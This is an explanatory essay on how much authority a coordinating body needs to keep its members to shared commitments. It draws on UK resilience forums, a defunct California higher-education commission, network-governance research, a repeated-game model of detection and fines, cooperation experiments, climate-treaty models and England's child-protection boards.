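# How much authority a coordinating body needs to make its members keep shared commitments

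## What is a coordinating body, and what powers can it have?

A coordinating body is an organisation that exists to align the actions of independent members that it does not own or run. Examples include treaty secretariats, industry associations, statewide education councils and local emergency boards. Each member, whether a state, a firm or a public agency, keeps its own management and budget after joining. Members are linked by shared commitments, which are things they have agreed that each of them will do. Many coordinating bodies can do very little when a member breaks a commitment. How much authority they would need to fix this is an old question in public administration and international relations. It also matters now to governments and companies that want to test AI models jointly or pool reports of AI incidents.

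Most police areas in England and Wales have a board of this kind, called a Local Resilience Forum. It brings together the police, fire and ambulance services, councils, health bodies and others that would have to respond to a flood or an epidemic. There were 42 forums in 2013, when the Cabinet Office wrote in *The role of Local Resilience Forums* that a forum is not a legal entity and has no powers to direct its members. A local government minister, Samantha Dixon, gave much the same account in a written answer of March 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2026) reproduces. She told the Commons that the forums are not statutory bodies and that the duties rest with the individual responders.

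Those duties come from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and are legally binding. The main front-line organisations, which the Act calls Category 1 responders, must co-operate with one another. So far as reasonably practicable, each must attend a forum meeting, or send someone who can represent it, at least once every six months. They must compile a register of local risks together, though each remains legally responsible for it. Nobody at the meeting can give another member orders, so a fire chief who attends and then changes none of her plans to meet her colleagues' wishes has not disobeyed anyone there. The forum can take a persistent problem to a higher tier of government, and the Act separately provides for monitoring and enforcement against a responder that fails in its statutory duties.

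The forum lacks both administrative and financial power. Administrative power is the right to give members orders, appoint their managers or approve their plans. Financial power is control over money that members need, or the right to charge or fine them. Kaiser (2011), in *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities*, a survey for the US Congress, reserves "coordination" for arrangements in which a lead agency directs the others, and calls voluntary work among relative equals "collaboration". By these definitions, a resilience forum collaborates. Kaiser concedes that the terms overlap and that official documents use them interchangeably. In the broader sense of "coordination", a body can coordinate members without commanding them.

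### Powers from weakest to strongest

A coordinating body without administrative or financial power may still have some influence over its members. Coordinating bodies can have roughly the following powers.

1. Convene: regular meetings let each member learn what the others intend and make absence visible.
2. Ask for information: a request creates a record of who answered and who did not.
3. Compel information: a duty to answer takes away the member's veto over what the body can know about it.
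4. Publish findings: publication brings in voters, customers, insurers and journalists, who may act on what they read.
5. Certify or expel: the body now controls a status that members value and can take it away.
6. Allocate money: members that need the funds have a reason to comply even if they care nothing for the status.
7. Fine: a penalty reaches members that are rich enough to do without a grant.
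8. Give orders: the body can require the act itself, where a fine only puts a price on failing to do it.
9. Call in a government: the case passes to an authority whose reach a member cannot escape by resigning.

A government is a backstop if it holds such a power in reserve for when the coordinating body cannot enforce a commitment. The order of the list is rough, and a body can hold a power near the bottom without those above it. A resilience forum, for example, can convene, ask and escalate, but has almost none of the powers in between. How much escalation achieves also depends on what the higher tier can do. The inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London recommended that the government consider letting a minister temporarily take over a Category 1 responder's functions. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists this recommendation as complete. But the government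 had promised to review the statutory powers of intervention, so the entry does not by itself mean that any minister has gained the new power. A wider review of the Act is due in 2027, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* invites views ahead of it.

A coordinating body can have a legal right to information but no quick way to enforce it, as seems to have happened in California. For more than 30 years the California Postsecondary Education Commission advised the state on its three public systems of higher education: the University of California, California State University and the community colleges. A 1999 law required all three to give the commission individual student records. The two university systems did not begin to do so until the mid-2000s, according to *Improving Higher Education Oversight* (2012), a study by the Legislative Analyst's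 Office, which advises the legislature on policy.

Once the commission had the records, it could match a community-college student's file with her later university file and study transfers without asking the systems for permission. When the commission closed in 2011, its data went to the community colleges' central office, and each system then considered itself in sole control of its own records. Outside analysts who wanted to study transfers needed the consent of the institutions they were studying. The Legislative Analyst's Office saw a potential conflict of interest in this and argued for an independent custodian.

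The commission also reviewed proposals for new campuses and degree programmes. Authority to review a plan is weaker than administrative power, which would include the right to refuse it. Although the legislature had named these reviews among the commission's priorities in 2008, the Legislative Analyst's Office judged that the commission had not been influential in either area in its last years.

### Who does the governing

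Bodies with identical powers can differ in who runs them, and that may affect how far members comply. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) proposed what is now the standard scheme for classifying how networks are run. It defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations working towards a collective goal as well as their own. No member owns another, and the paper describes conformity to the network's rules as "purely voluntary".

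They distinguish three forms of network governance. Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, with no separate administration. In the lead-organisation form, one member, typically the largest or best funded, takes the main decisions and does the administrative work, as a hospital might for a group of local clinics. In the third form, the members or a government set up a separate organisation only to govern the network. It may be one person or an office with a director, staff and board. A resilience forum is closest to the first form because it doesn't exist apart from its members. The California commission resembles the third, since it had its own staff and a board that included representatives of the institutions.

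Provan and Kenis argue that no form is best everywhere. Each should work under particular conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for joint skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members govern | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| A lead member governs | Thin, centred on the lead member | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| A separate organisation governs | Moderate; members monitor the organisation | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

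The number of members matters because a network in which everybody must deal with everybody soon spends its time on meetings. Six members make 15 pairs, and twenty make 190. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance suits networks of fewer than six to eight organisations. Trust matters because members who govern together need confidence in one another, whereas under a lead organisation each needs a working relationship only with the leader. When members disagree about goals, a lead organisation can settle the matter, although Provan and Kenis doubt that this lasts. "Joint skills" are abilities the network as a whole needs, such as monitoring quality, resolving disputes or dealing with a demanding funder. Individual members often lack them, and a separate organisation can hire people who have them.

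They derive eight propositions from this. One is that a mismatch between form and conditions leads to failure, dissolution or a change of form, and three restate the rows of the table. Another three concern tensions that every network has to manage, between efficiency and inclusion, between legitimacy among members and legitimacy with outsiders, and between flexibility and stability. The last is a prediction that networks will gradually move from shared governance to governance by a lead or separate organisation, and rarely move back.

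Provan and Kenis's scheme leaves out what the governing organisation is entitled to do, which is a large gap for anyone asking about authority. Its four conditions describe only the members and the task. They mention that a lead organisation may control access to outside funds, and that governments sometimes use targeted funding to start a network, but their table puts a secretariat that can demand data in the same row as one that can only ask for it.

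Researchers have cited the scheme far more often than they have tested it. In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues started with 1,357 journal articles that cited the original and kept 184 empirical studies of whole networks. Kenis was reviewing his own theory, which makes their harsh verdict more persuasive. The studies found all three forms, along with hybrids, but only six considered all four conditions, and another six considered three. Two studies explicitly supported the proposition about separate administrative organisations, one supported it implicitly and one gave a mixed result. On lead organisations, one study partly confirmed the prediction and another partly contradicted it. The reviewers call the evidence on the four conditions "small and primarily anecdotal" and consider all eight propositions unverified.

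Some of this is due to the studies' methods. About 85 per cent were case studies, and 77 per cent used data from a single period, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a network's form made it succeed. The review also reports that networks with a lead or separate organisation are more often associated with effectiveness than those that govern themselves. Its own tallies weaken that finding, because scholars have studied the first two forms more. Among studies of a single form, 3 of the 12 on shared governance examined effectiveness, against 10 of 35 on lead organisations and 11 of 50 on separate ones. Van den Oord and colleagues found cases that drifted towards central control, as predicted, and at least two that moved the other way. In one of these, a lead-organisation network began sharing governance with its members after a breakdown of trust. The table is best read as a set of reasonable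 hypotheses, not as an established guide to designing a new body.

### What counts as keeping a role

"Effective" can mean several things. Five measures are useful for a body that holds members to shared commitments: whether the body survives, whether its members take part (by turning up, sending data or paying dues), whether they comply with the commitments, whether they act differently than they otherwise would have, and whether outcomes improve for the people the arrangement should benefit.

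Kenis and Provan (2009), in *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance*, argue that choosing among such criteria is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle, and that a network can do well on one criterion and badly on another. In an earlier study of four mental-health networks, Provan and a colleague found that the networks ranked differently depending on whether clients, their case managers or their families rated them. Kenis and Provan add that a criterion is fair only if the network could in principle influence its score. Whether it could depends on the network's form, its age, and whether its members founded it voluntarily or a government imposed it. Health and social-service networks may need three to five years to benefit their clients, so a two-year-old network should not be judged a failure because its clients are not yet better off.

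Attendance at the resilience forums is a legal duty, so high attendance is weaker evidence of commitment than it would be in a voluntary association.

A coordinating body can evidently last a long time while doing well on only the first two of the five measures, as the California commission did. It survived for more than three decades. The institutions took part, and the Legislative Analyst's Office reports complaints that their representatives dominated its agenda. But compliance with the 1999 records law came years late, and the commission's reviews of new campuses and programmes made little difference to what anyone did. Successive studies of the state's higher education described institutions straying outside their missions and a decline in transfers from community colleges.

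Weak powers alone do not easily explain the commission's end. The governor vetoed its funding in 2011, citing ineffectiveness; its members did not vote to close it. The Legislative Analyst's Office points to a budget that had fallen by more than 60 per cent after inflation in eight years, many minor reporting duties, and policymakers who sometimes ignored the commission's advice. It adds that the commission had to stay on good terms with the institutions while publishing criticism of them, which resembles the tension Provan and Kenis describe between inside and outside legitimacy. *Coordinating California's Higher Education System* (2019) attributes the failure to a divided board and a lack of clear state goals. Any of these problems could bring down a body that had ample power over its members. The need for coordination also outlasted the commission. In October 2025 the state created a ten-member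 council that the Office of Assemblymember Mike Fong, in *Governor Gavin Newsom Signs AB 1098 To Strengthen California's Education-To-Career Pipeline* (2025), presented as the state's first coordinating body for education and workforce since the commission lost its funding.

### Depth, compliance and effect

Of the five measures, compliance is the one bodies most like to report, because it is easy to count, but it is also the easiest to misread. It does not measure the depth of a commitment, which is how far the commitment requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. Suppose ten chemical firms each promise to cut spills by 5 per cent, when equipment they had already ordered would have cut them by 6. All ten keep the promise and the association reports perfect compliance, but the promise has changed nothing. If the firms instead promise 20 per cent, and five achieve exactly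 that while the other five manage only 10, compliance is 50 per cent. Yet the average cut is 15 per cent, 9 points more than the firms would have made on their own.

Let *b* be what a member would have done without the commitment, *c* what the commitment requires and *a* what the member actually does, with larger numbers meaning more effort. The depth of the commitment is *c − b*, and its effect, the change it caused, is *a − b*. A member complies when *a* is at least *c*, so the effect of a commitment that is kept is at least as large as its depth. An observer can therefore infer an effect from high compliance only if they also know that the commitment was deep. If depth is zero, a member can comply fully without the commitment having any effect. This is why scholars can agree that most states keep most of their treaty promises and still disagree about whether treaties matter.

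In practice, nobody observes *b*, so researchers have to estimate it from a member's earlier record or from similar organisations that never joined. But the organisations most willing to join are often those that would have behaved well anyway. Some members fall short because they cannot do what they promised, and others because they would rather not. A low compliance rate may reflect a weak body or an ambitious commitment.

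The demand for student records in California had some depth, because the universities had not been handing over their files and took years to start. Their compliance would have looked very poor in any year up to the early 2000s. Yet according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, most of the people who dealt with the commission valued the resulting database more than any of its other work. By contrast, the rule that emergency services in England and Wales must meet twice a year probably requires little of organisations that already work alongside one another, and perfect attendance would show almost nothing about whether their plans fit together.

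## When do members keep a commitment that nobody can enforce?

Whether members keep a commitment that nobody can enforce depends largely on what they would gain by breaking it. Suppose two hospitals agree to record accidents in the same format so that they can compare them. Each may have preferred its own format, but once both have adopted one, a hospital that switches alone can no longer compare its records with the other's, so the agreement needs hardly any enforcement. Suppose they also agree to share a report of every accident, including the embarrassing ones. Each hospital learns from the other's reports, but it would do better still by reading them while holding back its own worst cases, so this agreement may not last without enforcement.

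Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguishes two kinds of problem that agreements between states address. In the first, the parties want to avoid the same outcome, such as radio stations drowning each other out, but disagree about which of several workable arrangements to adopt. In the second, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Stein calls the remedy for the first "coordination" and the remedy for the second "collaboration". Kaiser uses the same words for a different contrast, so "matching problems" and "temptation problems" are clearer names for the two kinds.

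Suppose one hospital values a shared format A at 4 and a shared format B at 3, a second values A at 3 and B at 4, and mismatched records are worth nothing to either. If both use A, the second hospital would lose 3 by moving to B on its own, even though it prefers B. Stein calls such a rule self-enforcing, by which he means that a member that departs from it is immediately worse off through its own act, even if nobody notices or retaliates.

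A body with a matching problem can therefore manage with little more than the power to call meetings, write the rule down and tell newcomers what it is. Choosing the rule is harder. Members may bargain for years, or settle on a compromise so loose that their records still don't match. Changing the rule later is also hard, because no member wants to move first. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that scholars were wrong to treat the temptation problem as the only obstacle to cooperation, because the two problems affect an institution's stability and adaptability differently.

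Most bodies face matching and temptation problems at once, sometimes in a single document. For example, members may solve a matching problem by agreeing on a form for reporting accidents, then create a temptation problem by promising to fill it in honestly.

### When compliance pays

The standard model of a temptation problem is the Prisoners' Dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each gain by informing on the other, but both do worse if both inform than if neither does. Suppose two members each receive 3 if both comply and 1 if neither does. If only one complies, that member receives 0 and the other receives 5. A member who breaks the agreement therefore receives 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. If the two meet only once and care only about these payoffs, both will break it.

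Members of a coordinating body usually meet again, which gives them something to lose. Suppose they deal with one another period after period with no known end. The model needs six quantities:

- *R* is what a member receives in each period when all comply.
- *T* is what a member receives in each period when it breaks the commitment and the others keep it.
- *P* is what each receives in every period after cooperation has collapsed.
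- *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight members give to the next period compared with this one.
- *q* is the chance, in each period, that the others detect a breach.
- *F* is the fine a breaker pays on detection.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is larger than *P*. The model assumes that detection ends cooperation for good.

A member that always complies receives *R* every period. Next period's *R* is worth *dR* today, the one after that is worth *d*²*R*, and so on, for a total of *R*/(1 − *d*).

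Now let *V* be the value of breaking the commitment and continuing to do so until the others find out. The breaker takes *T* at once. With probability *q* the others catch it. It then pays *F* and receives *P* in every later period, a stream worth *dP*/(1 − *d*) today. With probability 1 − *q* nobody notices, and the breaker starts the next period in the same position as before, which is worth *dV* today. So:

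*V* = *T* + *q*[*dP*/(1 − *d*) − *F*] + (1 − *q*)*dV*

Moving the terms in *V* to the left gives:

*V*[1 − *d*(1 − *q*)] = *T* − *qF* + *dqP*/(1 − *d*)

Compliance pays when *R*/(1 − *d*) is at least *V*. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and by [1 − *d*(1 − *q*)], which are both positive, turns this into:

*R*(1 − *d* + *dq*) ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* − (1 − *d*)*qF* + *dqP*

Collecting terms gives the condition:

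***dq*(*R* − *P*) + (1 − *d*)*qF* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)**

The right-hand side is the extra a member gains in each period by breaking the commitment, and the left-hand side is the future cooperation it could lose plus the fine it could face. Both of these are multiplied by *q*, so if the others can never detect a breach, *q* is zero and no fine is large enough to deter one.

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *d* = 0.5, the condition simplifies to *q* + 0.5*qF* ≥ 1. Without a fine, compliance is worthwhile only if detection is certain (*q* = 1). The table shows the smallest fine that makes compliance worthwhile at lower rates of detection, and what happens if the breaker's payoff rises to 7.

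| Chance of detection per period | Fine needed if *T* = 5 | Fine needed if *T* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 18 |

Better detection can partly replace penalties. Doubling the chance of detection from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the necessary fine from 3 to 0.5. This helps a body with no financial power, which may be able to improve its information without acquiring any right to punish. Requests for data, a duty to answer and the right to inspect all raise *q*. When *T* is 7, however, even perfect detection is not enough without a penalty of at least 2. The penalty, *F*, need not be a fine. It can be anything the breaker loses on exposure, such as a certificate or a large customer.

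Deeper commitments are usually more tempting to break, because a member that must do more saves more by not doing it. They may also raise what everyone gains from compliance. If *T* rises to 7 while *R* rises from 3 to 4, the fine needed at *q* = 0.8 is 0.75, compared with 3 if *R* had not changed. A deeper commitment therefore needs more detection, larger penalties or both if the burden of keeping it grows faster than the shared benefit.

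Patience helps a great deal. If *d* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, a one-in-four chance of detection is enough to deter a breaker with *T* = 5, even without a fine. The political scientist James Fearon identified a drawback of patience in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Parties who expect an agreement to last have more reason to keep it, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. This can make the agreement harder to reach.

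There are also good reasons to doubt that real members meet the condition. Stein thought that indefinite repetition was rare in international politics. States can disappear, so their leaders treat the game as finite, and the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation leads them to defect first. A known last period undermines cooperation even when it is far away. Members have no reason to comply in the last period, so the threat of ending cooperation can't deter defection in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

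The threat in the model is also blunt. If one firm in an association of twenty cheats, the other nineteen can punish it only by giving up cooperation among themselves, which they would probably rather not do. A body that can expel the cheat while the others keep cooperating has a more believable threat.

A solution that helps the members is not always good for everyone else. Stein notes that companies that want to fix prices also face a Prisoners' Dilemma, and the public is better off if they fail to escape it. This is one reason antitrust law limits the punishments competitors may agree on.

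### Talk and fines in the laboratory

If people acted only on their payoffs, unenforced promises, which game theorists call "cheap talk", would have no effect in a game with a known end. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* gives an example in which two countries each pledge to match part of the other's emission cuts. If both are free to go back on the pledge, the only equilibrium is the one they would have reached without it.

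Experiments with people give different results. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested talk alone, fines alone and the two together. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports the main numbers from these and similar experiments. In every round, each member of a group of eight divided tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource. Like a fishing ground, the resource paid well while total investment was low and badly once the group overused it. Each person gained by investing a little more in it, but the whole group shared the loss, so theory predicted overuse.

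Groups that could not talk or punish overused the resource. Those with 10 tokens per person earned 37 per cent of the most they could have made from it. Those with 25 tokens per person, who could do more damage, earned −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better by leaving it alone.

In the talk experiments, subjects played ten rounds in silence and then met face to face before each later round. They agreed on how much everyone should invest, then decided privately at their terminals. Afterwards they could see the group's total but not who had invested what. Once they could talk, the 10-token groups earned close to 100 per cent of the maximum, and subjects broke the agreement only 19 times in 368. The 25-token groups earned 62 per cent on average and broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. The only punishment was verbal criticism aimed at no one by name. One subject complained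 that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Ostrom reports that such remarks were often enough to bring the offender back into line.

The experimenters then let 25-token groups fine each other. Each subject saw the others' individual decisions and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. Subjects who cared only about their own earnings should never pay to punish, because the punisher bears the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares, but these subjects punished a lot. Gross earnings rose to 39 per cent of the maximum, but the fees and fines used up the gain. Some subjects who had been fined seem to have retaliated blindly against whoever had invested least, suspecting them of imposing the fines. Groups that could talk once before the fining began earned 85 per cent, or 69 per cent after fees and fines.

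The net figure of 69 per cent is only a little above the 62 per cent that the 25-token groups achieved by talking before every round. This small difference suggests that most of the improvement came from having an agreement, and that fines did little good without one.

Ostrom also describes six groups of experienced subjects who could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four adopted a joint plan with fines between 10 cents and a dollar. They earned 93 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that adopted no such plan earned 56 per cent, with a defection rate of 42 per cent. But the groups chose their own rules, and groups that are good at reaching agreement may also be good at keeping it. Six groups are too few to tell whether that or the plan explains the difference.

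*Learning from regulatory failure* describes a later experiment with the same limitation but more groups. Of these groups, 96 per cent agreed to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third set up any system of penalties, and 54 per cent explicitly decided against one. People seem much more willing to make promises than to set up ways to enforce them. The groups with penalties conserved more, with a median of about 398 tokens against 358.

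### Would people join a group that can punish?

Members of a coordinating body can often leave, so a punishment that works in a group nobody can leave may drive them away. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (*Science*, 2006). They put 84 participants into groups of 12 for 30 rounds. In each round, participants first chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to give to a common project. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In a community of twelve, a person who gave one token got back about 0.13, so each person always earned more by giving nothing, even though everyone would earn more if all gave than if nobody did.

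Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community with sanctions, people could spend these to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

In the experiment in Gürerk's doctoral thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007), most participants at first avoided the community with sanctions. A minority of strong cooperators joined it, contributed generously and punished free riders harshly, which was expensive for everybody in the early rounds. Once the free riders began to contribute, punishments became rare, the community became the more profitable one and the others moved in. By the last round, 93 per cent of participants had joined it. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum average of 52 for a fully cooperative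 group. The few left in the other community contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

The original result came from seven groups in one laboratory, which is thin evidence, but it has held up fairly well. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria set in advance; Oxford and Warsaw did not. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and they earned 42.6 tokens against 41.3 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Warsaw, a large majority chose sanctions, but their higher earnings were not statistically significant either.

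In Gürerk's follow-up experiments, when the sanctioning community could only reward, contributions began fairly high and then declined. When it could only punish, it did as well as the community with both powers. Newcomers who had seen the results of earlier groups were less reluctant to join and wasted less on punishment. A new body might get the same benefit by showing prospective members the record of a similar one.

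### What eight people at terminals leave out

These experiments are good evidence that people sometimes cooperate without an outside authority. They are weaker evidence about firms and states, and sample size is only a minor part of the reason.

In the fining experiments each subject saw exactly what the others had done, at no cost, so *q* was 1. A coordinating body may spend most of its effort trying to find out what its members did. The experimenters also collected the fines, and a student who disliked a penalty could not appeal, refuse to pay or hire a lawyer. Fellow members imposed the fines, but enforcing them required a power to take money that many coordinating bodies lack. The talk experiments more closely resemble the situation of such bodies, and in those experiments the defection rate more than doubled when the subjects had more tokens to misuse.

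In Gürerk's experiment, a person who chose the community without sanctions gave up any share of what the other community produced. In other settings, outsiders often still benefit from what members do. A country that stays out of a climate treaty still enjoys the cooler climate, and a firm outside a safety scheme may benefit from the industry's improved reputation. Leaving is much more attractive when outsiders keep these benefits.

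Organisations also differ from people in how they respond to disapproval. Ostrom's subjects scolded one another and seemed ashamed to have broken a promise made face to face minutes earlier. In an organisation, the official who signs a commitment may have left by the time a successor breaks it, and that successor answers to shareholders or voters who never promised anything. But organisations keep records and can care about a reputation for decades, so they may not always be less reliable than people. Experiments with small groups of students cannot settle the question.

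Even when the members are individuals, the fines they impose on one another can fall on the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran similar games with 16 groups of participants from different societies and found that punishing people who had cooperated was widespread. Ostrom's subjects were quick to punish, but they did not use the punishment that the repeated-game condition relies on, a permanent end to cooperation. The condition is useful for working out incentives but is a poor description of how people respond to a broken promise.

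### Joining and staying

So far, this section has covered only whether members comply after they have joined. According to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, an ambitious treaty must give countries a reason to join with a deep commitment, a reason to stay and a reason to comply. A treaty that punishes cheating severely may fail to give them a reason to join or stay, because countries that expect to cheat will stay out.

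In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett analysed how countries decide whether to join an agreement and stay in it. In models of this type, each country decides whether to sign, and the signatories then choose the level of effort that is best for them as a group. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that this automatically rewards joining and punishes leaving. When a country joins, the other signatories do more, and when it leaves they do less, which hurts them as well as the country that left.

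A simplified example with invented numbers shows how weak this punishment is. Suppose 100 identical countries share a polluted sea. Cleaning up one unit of pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country will clean up alone. Three signatories won't either, because if each cleaned up one unit, each would receive 9 at a cost of 10. Four signatories will, since each would receive 12 and gain 2.

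An agreement among four countries is stable because if one leaves, the other three stop cleaning and the leaver's gain falls from 2 to 0. If a fifth country signs, each member gains 5. But if one of the five then leaves, the other four still find it worthwhile to continue, so the leaver gains 12 without cleaning. It therefore leaves, as would a member of any larger agreement. The treaty ends up with 4 members out of 100 and achieves 4 per cent of the possible gain.

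If the benefit of each unit falls from 3 to 0.11, cleaning up is worthwhile for signatories only when there are at least 91 of them. An agreement among 91 countries is stable because if one leaves, the other 90 stop cleaning up. But the low benefit that makes the agreement so large also leaves little to gain from it. If all 100 countries cleaned up, each would gain only 1, compared with 290 when the benefit was 3.

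Barrett reached the same conclusion in a more general model. A self-enforcing agreement can hold many countries only when cooperating would gain them little over acting alone. Having many signatories is therefore no evidence that a treaty requires much of them. In his model, countries are identical and can bargain only with their own effort, whereas real countries can pay each other, care about their reputations and link one issue to another. Whether real treaties do better than the model is an empirical question.

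In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members commit to a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside it. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than meeting the carbon price would.

The tariff must rise faster than the carbon price. If each further tonne of emissions is harder to cut than the last, doubling the price roughly doubles both the tonnes cut and their average cost, so the total cost rises about fourfold. A country that would spend 0.1 per cent of its income to meet a price of $25 a tonne would spend about 0.4 per cent at $50 and 1.6 per cent at $100. If each percentage point of tariff costs the country 0.1 per cent of its income, the club needs tariffs of about 1, 4 and 16 per cent to match those costs. These figures are illustrative and leave out the country's own benefit from a better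 climate.

In Nordhaus's simulations, which divided the world into 15 regions, deeper commitments needed larger penalties, as in the repeated game. Without tariffs, the only stable clubs cut emissions very little. Tariffs of a few per cent were enough to hold a large club together at modest carbon prices. At $100 a tonne, even the highest tariff he tried, 10 per cent, did not bring every region into the club.

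A tariff of the right size also turns the temptation problem into a matching problem, because each country prefers to be inside the club once enough others have joined. *Earth stewardship* describes the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, as a case in which the threat of trade restrictions against outsiders helped cause this change.

Few coordinating bodies have anything as valuable as market access to withhold. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* reports wide agreement that punishment is very hard to implement in international agreements. A tariff also costs the countries that impose it. Nordhaus's model assumes that everyone can see who charges the agreed carbon price. If members could secretly exempt favoured industries, the club would need inspectors or a higher tariff.

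## What happens to public boards that cannot direct or fund their members?

Unlike countries, which can stay out of a climate club, public agencies can rarely leave their boards. A police force is tied to its county, and the law may require it to attend. It can still hold back by sending a junior officer, disputing its share of the bill or leaving requests for information unanswered. England's arrangements for protecting children from abuse are a good case for studying how much this matters, because the government has redesigned them twice this century while the main members have stayed much the same.

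### Child protection in England

Child abuse often becomes clear only when several organisations combine what they know. A hospital may see a bruise, a school may notice absences, and the police may have a record of violence at the same address. In the 1970s, after a child's death, the government required local authorities to set up committees of the agencies involved, which later became Area Child Protection Committees. The committees were based on government guidance and had no statutory powers.

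Victoria Climbié, aged eight, died in London in 2000 after months of cruelty by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Social workers, police officers and doctors had all dealt with her, but none stopped the abuse. Lord Laming's public inquiry reported in 2003, and the Children Act 2004 replaced the existing local child protection committees with Local Safeguarding Children Boards. The Act set the boards' membership, which included councils, health services, the police and schools, and required the main agencies to cooperate. The boards had to coordinate their members' work and ensure it was effective, but they could not order any member to act.

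| Arrangement | Basis | Main duty | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area committees, from the 1970s | Government guidance | Develop a local approach to child protection | None |
| Safeguarding boards, under the Children Act 2004 | Statute | Coordinate members' work and ensure it is effective | Could require information, but not give orders or set contributions |
| Safeguarding partners, under the Children and Social Work Act 2017 | Statute | Council, police and NHS make joint arrangements for their area | Other agencies named in the arrangements must follow them, but none of the three can direct the other two |

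The *Wood Report* (Wood, 2016), a review that ministers commissioned, drew on reviews of more than 80 of the boards by Ofsted, which inspects children's services. The best boards had clear governance, a few priorities and a readiness to challenge their members, but Ofsted found these qualities in under a quarter of those it reviewed. Only a small number held agencies to account for their services.

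Of the people in the field who answered Wood's questions, 62.5 per cent said the boards coordinated services effectively, and 52.8 per cent said they ensured that the services were effective. He found these figures shocking because he wanted support close to 100 per cent, but few public bodies would meet that standard. Fewer respondents credited the boards with ensuring effective services, which, unlike coordination, requires a board to confront its own members. However, the gap is only ten points, and the respondents chose to take part.

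Funding was a constant problem. There was no standard formula for sharing a board's costs, and many chairs reported that the main agencies could not agree on consistent contributions. In the NHS, the bodies that bought services and the hospitals that provided them sometimes tried to get each other to pay. The Children's Society, a charity, found that the income of 32 boards ranged from £0.81 to £6.95 for each young person in the area. Some of this difference may reflect economies of scale, since the lowest figure came from a large county.

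The boards could legally require schools to provide information, but council directors, police officers and NHS staff told Wood that this was becoming harder, especially with schools that councils did not run. Senior people often stayed away from meetings, with some reason. One police area with five children's boards, plus boards for vulnerable adults, counted 1,200 meetings that officers had to attend in a year. Much of the work of coordination therefore fell to the members' own staff and was not counted in any board's budget.

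The boards had other problems besides a lack of power. Ministers had widened their remit from abuse within families to issues such as trafficking, online grooming and radicalisation, without giving them matching resources. Government departments demanded local cooperation but cooperated little themselves, and local agencies sometimes cited their own department's guidelines as a reason not to commit to a joint decision. A board also depended heavily on its chair's ability, and Wood thought the boards could not answer the question "what happens when the power of a chair to influence partners fails?"

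Many of the people Wood consulted wanted a board with more authority over its members, which they often called "teeth". Police and crime commissioners, whom voters elect to oversee police forces, offered to lead the work. Wood turned them down because councils hold the main legal duties in child protection and have the direct link to the family courts. Others argued that the government should abolish the joint statutory duties, since each agency already had its own and the boards had not solved the problems that led to their creation. Wood rejected that as well.

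His solution was to make the members (the council, the police and the NHS) jointly responsible for the arrangements in their area. Each would name a chief officer with the authority to commit the organisation. These officers would form a small group and discuss only what senior leaders had to settle together, such as budgets, data sharing and how to respond to poor performance. A separate process, with an independent element, would check whether the arrangements worked. The design relied on the officers to make their own organisations act, and gave no coordinating body power over the three agencies.

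The 2017 Act adopted the three-partner model, abolished the boards and gave every area until September 2019 to change over. Wood then reviewed the results, and Community Care reported his findings in 2021. Organisations in 117 of the 132 partnership areas answered his survey. He saw "grounds for optimism" and some improvement in practice, but he also found that funding problems, too little government support and insufficiently senior police representatives were limiting the partnerships' impact. He was assessing a reform he had designed, so his criticisms are more persuasive than his optimism.

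Two of those three complaints, about money and seniority, repeat earlier ones about the boards. Moving from guidance to statute, and then from a board's duty to a joint duty, did not settle who should pay. There are still three partners, although integrated care boards took over the NHS role in 2022 from the local groups that had bought health services.

None of this shows whether children became safer. Formal investigations of suspected harm rose by almost 80 per cent between 2009–10 and 2014–15. That could mean there was more abuse or that agencies were better at noticing it, and nobody can say how many investigations there would have been without the boards.

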